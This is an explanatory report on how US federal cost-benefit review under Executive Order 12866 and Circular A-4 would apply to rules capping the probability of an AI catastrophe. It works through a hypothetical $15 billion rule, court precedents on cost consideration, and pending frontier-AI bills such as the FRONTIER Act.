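# Federal Cost-Benefit Review of Rules on AI Catastrophe: Circular A-4, the Value of Lives and Tolerable Risk

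## What federal cost-benefit review is and where AI rules stand

Federal cost-benefit review is how the White House checks a US government agency's major rules before the agency issues them. The agency estimates a draft rule's costs and benefits, in dollars as far as it can, and White House officials review the estimate. Presidents have required some form of this review since 1981, and agencies have decades of practice with it in fields such as car safety and air quality, but no such practice with artificial intelligence. An agency that wanted to set a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and then put a dollar value on a very large number of deaths.

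### How a federal rule comes about

A federal rule begins with a law in which Congress gives an agency a task, such as setting safety standards for cars, and usually leaves the detail to the agency. The agency's staff then draft a proposed rule. For a major rule, they also write a regulatory analysis, which sets out the rule's costs, its benefits and the alternatives to it. The agency sends the draft and analysis to the White House for a first review, then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may comment on the proposal, and most comments come through the website Regulations.gov. The agency must answer the significant comments and often changes the rule in response. It sends the revised version to the White House for a second review before publishing the final rule, which has the force of law.

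The last possible stage is a court challenge. A company or campaign group that objects to the rule can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, and a judge can strike the rule down as "arbitrary or capricious". The legal scholar Michael Livermore explained in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that the regulatory analysis is part of the record the judge reads. A poor estimate can therefore lead a judge to strike down a rule that the White House has already cleared.

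The White House reviews rules under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. The order requires an agency to assess the costs and benefits of a significant rule, including those it cannot quantify, and to proceed only if it concludes, with reasons, that the benefits justify the costs. The word "justify" deliberately softened President Reagan's 1981 order, which had required benefits to outweigh costs. The agency should choose the alternative with the largest net benefits unless the statute requires a different approach. Rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year need the fullest analysis. Because an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, it cannot override a statute.

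The reviewers work at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They read the draft and its analysis, share them with other interested agencies, and question the agency that wrote them. They can ask for changes or send a rule back, but they do not write rules. Livermore describes the office as overstretched and underfunded for its existing work.

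Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance on how to do the analysis. The agency explains why the rule is needed, describes the baseline (what would happen without the rule), and estimates the effects of the rule and each serious alternative relative to that baseline. If the agency cannot estimate some quantity, it can use break-even analysis to find how large that quantity must be for benefits to equal costs. OMB issued the 48-page circular in 2003 and a version nearly twice as long in 2023. It has since rescinded the 2023 version, though the White House's *Regulatory Matters* index, archived from the Biden years, still lists that version as current.

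### The basic sums

An imaginary road-safety rule shows how the arithmetic works. The rule requires a braking sensor on one million new trucks at $950 each, for an upfront cost of $950 million. Each sensor lasts ten years and lowers a driver's annual chance of dying in a crash from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000.

The analyst starts by calculating expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Each driver's risk falls by 1 in 100,000, so across a million drivers the rule prevents an expected ten deaths a year. The actual number might be six in one year and fourteen in another, but over many years it would average about ten.

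The agency then puts a money value on those ten deaths. Agencies base this value on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, not on the worth of any particular person's life. Suppose each driver would pay $130 a year to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Then 100,000 drivers would together pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. That $13 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). At that value, avoiding ten deaths is worth $130 million a year.

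The cost falls at once, though, while the benefits arrive over a decade. To compare the two, analysts reduce future amounts by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. At 3 percent, the $130 million that arrives in the tenth year has a present value of about $97 million, and the benefits from all ten years add up to $1.11 billion. Net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs, both in present value, come to about $159 million, so the rule passes. At 7 percent, the same benefits are worth only $913 million, and costs exceed benefits by $37 million.

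Break-even analysis calculates how large a rule's benefits must be to cover its cost. At a 3 percent discount rate, the sensors must prevent about 8.6 deaths a year to break even. An agency unsure whether they would prevent ten can still ask its engineers whether the number is likely to be above nine.

### Fixing a probability, or listing safeguards

A tolerable probability is the highest chance of a stated catastrophe, over a stated period, that a rule allows. For example, a rule might allow no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an AI incident that kills 100,000 Americans. The period matters because a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 100 over a century. It also matters whose activity the limit covers. If the limit applied to each developer separately and ten developers each ran a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the country would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 even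 though all ten complied with the law.

The rule also has to define a catastrophe. US bills set the threshold at somewhere between 50 and 100 deaths, or at $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Livermore uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger events, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or the end of humankind.

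Lawmakers have mostly preferred lists of safeguards. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes for frontier AI, the most capable models, and found the same four duties in all of them: a developer must write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess what dangerous things its models can do, and take measures against them. An inspector can check whether a company has done each of these, but can't tell from that how much risk remains. A company could carry out all four in good faith, and the yearly chance of disaster could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

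A rule that sets a tolerable probability instead states how much risk may remain and lets the company work out how to meet that limit. Executive Order 12866 favours this approach, under which agencies should, where feasible, set a performance objective and leave the manner of compliance to the firm. But most performance objectives concern something that people can measure. A brake standard can set a stopping distance, for example, and a tester can measure whether a truck meets it. There is no comparable test for a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The regulator would have to rely on estimates based largely on evidence that the developer holds, and would probably end up requiring a list of safeguards as well, if only to make the estimates believable.

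The two approaches also require different estimates. For a list of safeguards, the analyst has to estimate how much each one lowers the risk. A numerical limit directly gives the "with the rule" figure, provided that companies comply, but the analyst still has to estimate the baseline risk and the cost of reducing it to the limit.

A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure. The tests could give analysts badly needed evidence, but they would not determine what likelihood is too high.

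### The federal position in December 2026

No federal rule sets a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe. The government relies mainly on promises made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

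The companies promised to keep their tools from breaking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither promise involves a figure for the chance of a disaster. Under deadlines that followed in early December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026)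 on 6 December.

Earlier federal arrangements for testing models were voluntary too. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release. None of these arrangements is a rule, so no agency has had to publish an estimate of what they cost or how many lives they might save. CSIS notes that the government has also used binding powers, through an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June 2026. The directive restricts who may use the models but sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

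Binding rules would most likely need a new statute, and Congress has not passed one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that the president still opposed federal legislation.

The proposals have since become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones as of 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would write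 the administration's existing practice into law. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and models would have to meet federal safety standards, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Those standards would be the natural place to set a tolerable probability of catastrophe, if the regulator chose to set one. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

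Livermore's article, though four years older than these bills, helps explain why cost-benefit review has played so little part in the subject. OIRA reacts to what agencies send it, so economists criticize badly designed proposals, but nobody has to estimate the costs of inaction when an agency proposes nothing. That arrangement makes sense if agencies are too eager to regulate and mainly need restraint, a view Livermore calls a caricature. Livermore thinks agencies are more likely to fail by doing too little about large risks, and that OIRA should look for those risks itself. There is some precedent for this, since OIRA under George W. Bush sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act where the benefits looked likely to exceed the costs.

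Livermore also argues that institutional obstacles matter more than methodological ones. This convincingly explains why no such analysis is under way, but it is less convincing for an agency that has decided to act. That agency would need a baseline probability of catastrophe and a value for mass deaths, and past rules on cars and air pollution offer only limited help with either.

### The sample rule

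There is no real rule to examine, so the arithmetic uses a hypothetical one. Its figures are round numbers chosen for convenience, not estimates of the actual danger or of the cost of reducing it.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost | $15 billion, all at the start |
| Catastrophe | One AI incident that kills 100,000 Americans |
| Yearly chance without the rule (baseline) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance with the rule (tolerable probability) | 1 in 10,000 |
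| Duration | 20 years |
| VSL | $13 million |

The probabilities are for the whole country, whichever developer is at fault, and stay the same from year to year. The calculations are based on full compliance by companies and a death toll of exactly 100,000 in every catastrophe, about 2,000 times the lowest threshold in the bills. They leave out injuries and property damage.

At $13 million each, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1.3 trillion. The sample rule lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 9 in 10,000, so it prevents an expected 90 deaths a year, worth $1.17 billion. This benefit is larger than the truck rule's but much less evenly spread over time. The truck rule saves roughly ten people every year, so a few years of accident statistics would show whether it was working. The sample rule's 90 is a long-run average, because the rule saves nobody in nearly every year and 100,000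 people once in a long while.

Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such incident is about 2 percent without the rule and 0.2 percent with it. Because an incident is unlikely either way, 20 years without one would be almost no evidence that the $15 billion spent on the rule had done any good.

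## Finding the legal test the analysis must meet

The statute under which an agency writes a rule determines how it can use figures like the sample rule's. The agency might have to weigh the $15 billion cost against the 90 lives a year the rule is expected to save, or ignore the cost entirely, because Executive Order 12866 applies only as far as the statute permits. Bull and Ellig (2019) sorted regulatory statutes by how closely Congress directs the agency, separating those that require a particular alternative from those that name benefits for the agency to consider, and examined how the difference affects judges' review of the economic analysis. No statute on AI catastrophe exists yet, so the best guide is how courts have read the statutes on air quality, workplace safety and pipelines.

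### What statutes let an agency weigh

Some statutes bar agencies from considering cost when they set standards. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. When the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking companies argued that it should have considered cost. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia reasoned that Congress would not have used vague phrases about health to grant a power as important as weighing costs. The EPA still prepares a regulatory analysis for these standards and sends it to OIRA, but it cannot base the standards on that analysis. Under an AI statute worded the same way, the agency could not consider the sample rule's $15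 billion cost in setting the standard.

*Whitman* also bears on who may choose a tolerable probability. A lower court had held that the EPA's reading of the Act gave it no principle for deciding how much pollution is too much, so the agency was in effect making law. The Supreme Court held that Congress need only supply an intelligible principle, not a precise criterion, and it reaffirmed that approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress could therefore pass an AI statute that leaves the tolerable probability to a regulator.

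Under other statutes, cost matters only if it is more than an industry can bear. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Textile companies challenged its limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, because OSHA had not shown that the benefits justified the cost. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. It read "feasible" to mean capable of being done, and concluded that Congress had already weighed costs and benefits by putting workers' health above everything except what would make protection unachievable. An analyst working under such a statute would study developers' finances and engineering and would have little use for a VSL. Financial feasibility might be easier to show, since companies that raise tens of billions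 of dollars could probably afford their share of $15 billion. Technical feasibility is harder to show. Courts have let OSHA require what only the most advanced plants had achieved, but no AI developer has demonstrated a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and it is unclear what a demonstration would look like.

A list of safeguards fits better with statutes that require the "best" available technology. McCubbin (2006), in *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, traced how Congress rejected health-based programmes as the main tool of the Clean Water Act and turned to technology standards. She argued that choosing the "best" technology still requires weighing its cost against the risk it removes. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), a case about fish killed in power plants' cooling systems, the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to compare costs and benefits where the statute neither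 required nor prohibited it.

In the Benzene case of 1980, formally *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that OSHA must find a significant risk before it regulates at all. OSHA had cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many workers fell ill at the old limit. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and left the agency to choose a threshold between these two levels.

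Both illustrations concern the risk to one exposed person, which is easy to confuse with the chance of a catastrophe. The sample rule's baseline is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an incident, but the deaths are spread over about 340 million Americans. Each person's chance of dying in an incident is therefore about 1 in 3.4 million a year, or 1 in 75,000 over a 45-year working life. That is well inside Stevens's range, and his opinion gives no way to decide whether such a risk is significant. For the country as a whole, the same baseline means an expected 100 deaths a year. An AI statute that borrowed the phrase "significant risk" would need to specify whether it meant the risk to each person or to the whole country.

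The case also puts the burden of proof on the agency, which matters when experts disagree. OSHA may lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists support its assumptions, but it has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. Suppose an AI regulator gave 60 percent weight to forecasts that put the danger far below the threshold and 40 percent to forecasts that put it far above. The regulator would fail the Benzene test because it gave a significant risk less than even odds, even though the pessimistic forecasts could make the expected harm large.

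In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court moved towards requiring agencies to consider cost. Congress had told the EPA to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA had decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. The EPA estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the directly measurable benefits at $4 million to $6 million. The Court held, by five votes to four, that no sensible reading of "appropriate" excludes cost, but it did not require a formal analysis in dollars. It also did not decide whether the EPA could count the $37 billion to $90 billion a year in benefits expected because the same equipment would also remove fine particles. An AI regulator would face the same unsettled question if its security requirements for preventing catastrophe also stopped a great deal of ordinary theft and fraud.

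Congress went further with pipelines. House Republicans promised in 1994 to impose "rationality" on safety regulation generally, but the next Congress remade only the pipeline programme in this way (Gosman, *Justifying Safety*, 2018). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2023), explained that the pipeline regulator must identify a standard's costs and benefits in a risk assessment and submit it to expert peer review and public comment. The regulator may issue the standard only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. When the industry challenged five standards, the D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled on each separately and sided with the industry on four, because the regulator had not adequately explained why their benefits outweighed their costs. If Congress used the same wording for AI, an agency that combined audits, security rules and a probability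 limit in one regulation could not count on total benefits exceeding total costs to protect a part whose own costs it had not justified.

### The FRONTIER Act's benefits-and-risk test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes closest of the proposals to a legal test for AI catastrophe. It grew out of a June House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its central term is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches such a level when its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

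Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral that day to two House committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The wording discussed here is from July, so analysts would need to check it against any revised bill.

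The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, calls the definition the "benchmark" for assessments by independent verification organizations. These government-licensed private bodies would examine the largest developers at least every six months. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Failing the benchmark would not in itself be an offence, but under this part of the bill developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaching duties such as hiring a verifier, giving it access and responding to its reports. If a verifier concludes that a failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The definition of imminent catastrophic risk does not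 mention benefits.

The Food and Drug Administration uses a similar test for drugs, approving one if its expected benefits outweigh its dangers. But the patient who takes a drug gets most of the benefit and bears most of the danger, while the people killed in an AI catastrophe might never have used the model. The bill does not specify whose benefits count against their deaths. A verifier could include the developer's profits, the time that users save, and gains to customers abroad. It could also include cures that the developer hopes for, since the benefits need only be "anticipated".

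The comparison also seems to count all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It would exclude an incident that killed 40 people, as well as millions of small frauds. A developer might also argue that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is too small to be "material", which would leave no risk to weigh against the benefits. But in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain merger was material by its probability together with its size. Under that approach, a small chance of 100,000 deaths would likely be material.

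The bill does not settle whether "outweigh" means a comparison of expected values. If it does, a model worth $50 billion a year to the public would pass without further safeguards even if it alone carried the sample rule's whole baseline risk. Its expected loss would be $1.3 billion a year, a thousandth of $1.3 trillion. The model would keep passing until the yearly chance of killing 100,000 people reached about 1 in 26, nearly 400 times the sample rule's limit.

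A stricter verifier would count only the benefits the model adds. If rival models already provided 95 percent of the same benefits, the remaining $2.5 billion would justify a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 520. Ten such models would together carry a yearly chance of about 1 in 52. The word "ensure" also suggests that the verifier must be more certain of the result. If credible estimates of the chance for the $2.5 billion model ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its expected loss would range from $130 million to $13 billion. A verifier who had to ensure that benefits exceeded the expected loss could hardly approve the model, though one who only had to find this likely might.

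The test for each model also differs from the regulatory analysis of a rule. The verifier compares a model's total benefits with its remaining risk, whereas in a regulatory analysis the agency compares a requirement's cost with the risk it removes. For the $50 billion model, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year and removed $1 billion of expected loss would clearly be worthwhile, but the benefits test would not require it, because the model already passes. An agency that only repeated the statutory definition in its regulations could satisfy the statute and still miss the largest net benefits. Executive Order 12866 would push the agency to require more, as far as the statute allowed.

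The bill would give that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to complete three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- licensing and oversight of the verifiers, including minimum requirements for their assessments;
- criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger further duties.

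All three would go through public notice and comment. The schedule is tight for novel rules, because OIRA alone may take up to 90 days to review each draft.

The requirements for verifiers' assessments look like the most natural place to set a tolerable probability. Without a set probability, each licence applicant would propose its own metrics and methods, and two verifiers could approve very different levels of risk. The framework requirements are less obvious, because the "risk thresholds" they must address concern whether a model has a dangerous capability. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer challenging a numerical limit would quote that description.

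The bill does not specify whether the Under Secretary should weigh the cost of the first two sets of regulations. Under *Entergy*, that silence probably permits weighing cost. For later changes to the framework requirements, the bill requires updates that are "necessary or appropriate", which is close to the phrase that the Court in *Michigan* read as requiring some attention to cost. It is unclear who would do this analysis. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the new official would hold nearly all the Act's responsibilities and that the bill does not mention CAISI, the existing federal testing body.

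### Other proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a Department of Energy programme to test for "adverse AI incidents". Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system, and the department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that, a year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

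Anthropic's draft bill uses the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, according to Kyrylenko (2026), *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*. With a threshold that low, the estimated benefit of a rule depends heavily on which event the agency analyzes. If the sample rule reduced the chance of an incident that killed 51 people by the same 9 in 10,000, its benefit would fall from $1.17 billion a year to about $600,000. Under a statute that covers all incidents with 51 or more deaths, the agency must estimate how likely incidents of each size are, and a single tolerable probability for all of them would make little sense.

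Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers both the framework and a House Democrat's draft, released the same day, that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such lawsuits bypass the regulatory analysis because judges and juries decide after the harm whether a developer took enough care.

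The House outline of the SAFE AI Act combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. An analyst would have to decide whether the baseline includes those laws. If it does, the analysis can credit the federal rule only with what it adds to them.

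### How courts test the analysis

Executive Order 12866 denies outsiders any right to enforce it, so a developer cannot sue an agency for departing from Circular A-4, and a safety group cannot sue OIRA for weakening a draft. But the order leaves other grounds for a lawsuit intact, and judges can examine much of the same material under the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary or capricious decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. That case concerned the repeal of a car-safety rule, so the duty applies equally to an administration that withdraws an AI rule.

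The D.C. Circuit held in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis to make a rule, a serious flaw in the analysis can make the rule unreasonable. The same flaw might not matter if the statute bars the agency from relying on such an analysis, as the one in *Whitman* did.

*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) shows how strictly judges can review a cost-benefit analysis. The EPA had banned nearly all asbestos products under a statute that let it act against "unreasonable" risks by the least burdensome adequate means. It estimated that the ban would save 148 lives if discounted, or 202 if not, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not worked out the costs and benefits of measures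 in between. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The EPA had also stopped counting benefits after 13 years and relied on unquantified benefits beyond that. The judges thought unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not justify a ban whose costs far exceeded its quantified benefits.

Under a similar statute, the sample rule's agency would need to analyse limits such as 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 alongside 1 in 10,000. If the benefits it had counted fell far short of the costs, it could not close the gap by saying that no monetary value can be put on human extinction. But much of the court's reasoning relied on the words "least burdensome", which Congress removed in 2016. The EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in commercial use in 2024.

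In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made it easier for shareholders to put their own candidates for company boards on the ballot. The commission was required by statute to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. The court found that it had relied on unpersuasive studies, made too little of studies pointing the other way, and failed to estimate what companies would spend on opposing candidates. Critics thought the judges had substituted their own reading of the research for the commission's, and another panel might have been more lenient. Still, the decision suggests fairly clearly that an AI agency may prefer one set of forecasts of catastrophe but has to engage with the others and explain its preference. The agency also can't use pessimistic forecasts of AI capability to calculate benefits and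 then switch to optimistic ones for the cost of compliance.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court in San Francisco did not let an agency avoid such a dispute by leaving the uncertain quantity out of its analysis. The car-safety agency had assigned no value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks, because estimates varied too widely. The judges answered that the value was "certainly not zero" and noted that the agency had put figures on other uncertain effects, such as congestion and energy security. An analysis that valued a lower chance of AI catastrophe at nothing because experts disagree would invite the same objection, as would one that ignored the medical or economic benefits that an AI rule might delay.

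Yet the Supreme Court had accepted an estimate of zero in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimating the environmental effects of nuclear power for licensing plants, assumed that buried waste would release no radioactivity in the long term. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption because the commission had examined the evidence, disclosed the uncertainty, and offset the zero with cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same estimate. Justice O'Connor added that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Forecasting AI catastrophe seems a good candidate for that deference if the agency has real expertise. A new office with few technical staff would have a weaker claim to it.

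The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the fuel economy agency had valued at zero an effect it accepted as real, while the nuclear commission had explained why a small risk could be left out of one estimate. The D.C. Circuit set a limit on the second approach in *New York v. NRC* (2012). The commission had concluded that fires in pools of spent nuclear fuel were very unlikely, and had not examined what a fire would do. The court held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences unless the probability is effectively zero. The case was decided under environmental law, where the Supreme Court called for more deference to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), but the 2012 decision is still a useful guide to explaining a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths.

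Judges defer less to agencies on the meaning of a statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. If the FRONTIER Act passed with its July definition, a court could uphold the Under Secretary's estimate of a model's danger on a thin but candid record. But the courts would probably decide for themselves whether "outweigh" refers to expected value and whose benefits count.

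## Taking the rule through White House review

A rule that satisfies its statute must still clear OIRA under Executive Order 12866, first as a proposal and again in its final form. In early 2025, President Trump signed one order that extended this review to independent commissions and another that required agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and capped the total cost of their rules. The sample rule could pass review on its merits and still break the cap, because the cap counts its $15 billion cost but not the deaths it avoids.

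### From draft to clearance

The agency first sends OIRA a list of the rules it plans, marking those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to designate others as significant. Under *Executive Order 12866* (Clinton, 1993), a rule is significant if it may (1) affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs or public safety; (2) conflict with another agency's plans; (3) alter the budgetary effect of federal benefit or loan programmes; or (4) raise novel legal or policy issues.

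The sample rule's first-year cost is 150 times the $100 million threshold. A rule that only made developers file reports might cost a few million dollars, but OIRA could still review it as novel. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, widened that ground in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) to include rules that raise concerns about "major questions". Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Almost any limit on how dangerous an AI model may be would raise such concerns and so qualify for review.

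President Biden doubled the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the old figure in 2025. Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA under Biden, argued that the higher figure saved agencies from analysing small rules in detail. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, object that Revesz offered no evidence that those analyses cost more than they are worth. A $15 billion rule exceeds both thresholds, but the choice between them could decide whether a cheaper AI rule gets a full analysis. Circular A-4 also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion, so the sample rule's agency could not submit its 1 in 1,000 baseline without analysing how uncertain that figure is.

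The agency then submits a complete draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and the regulatory analysis. For a rule over the $100 million threshold, the analysis must also cover feasible alternatives and explain why the agency rejected them. Since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, analysing looser limits for OIRA also helps the agency prepare for court.

An OIRA analyst called a desk officer circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices. For an AI rule, these would probably include the Defense and Energy Departments and the president's security and science advisers. The reviewers check the draft against the statute, the president's priorities and the analysis. The agency that wrote the draft then answers their comments or revises the text, often several times.

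OIRA has 90 days to review a rule, or 45 if it has reviewed the same material before and nothing important has changed. The OMB director can extend the review once by up to 30 days. The agency head can also ask for an extension, and the order sets no limit on its length. Some reviews run past 90 days. On 8 September, OIRA's public log, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), listed a proposed rule on biotechnology products that had been under review for 92 days.

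Together, these periods can exceed the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. A 90-day review, the usual 60-day comment period and a shortened 45-day second review add up to 195 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. The Under Secretary would have to either persuade OIRA to work faster or shorten the comment period.

During the review, anyone may ask OIRA for a meeting. Officials listen and may ask questions, but do not discuss the draft's contents. OIRA invites the agency to attend and forwards written material to it within ten working days. OIRA also publishes the date, the participants and any documents the participants provide. Under Biden these meetings moved largely online, so outsiders did not have to travel to Washington, and Graham and Noe expect that to last. A developer could use a meeting to argue that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is unattainable, and a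 safety group could argue that it is too lax. At the final stage, neither argument would get a public reply because the comment period would be over.

The review ends when OIRA clears the draft, with or without changes, or returns it, or when the agency withdraws it. After clearance the agency may make only editorial corrections before publication. It must then tell the public which changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. If OIRA had persuaded the agency to adopt a limit of 1 in 2,000, for instance, the expected deaths avoided would have fallen from 90 a year to 50, and readers could see the change but might not learn the reason for it. Clinton's order required OIRA to release all documents it exchanged with the agency during the review, but Clark's guidance treats most of them as confidential and provides for releasing only the first draft and letters between senior officials.

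### What OIRA can and cannot force

OIRA's strongest formal tool is the return letter, which sends a draft rule back to the agency with written reasons. OIRA can return a rule because the analysis is too weak or does not support the standard the agency chose, or because the rule conflicts with the president's priorities. An agency head who disagrees can reply in writing and take the dispute to the president, or to the vice president acting for the president. Outsiders cannot start this appeal. Return letters are a last resort, and an agency that expects one can withdraw the draft instead, which leaves much less of a public record.

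Clinton's order does not change the legal authority Congress gave agencies, and it lets an agency publish a rule if the review period expires and OIRA has not returned the draft. But the president can usually dismiss agency heads, so few would publish over the objections of the president's staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) describes OIRA's approval as generally necessary before an agency can proceed.

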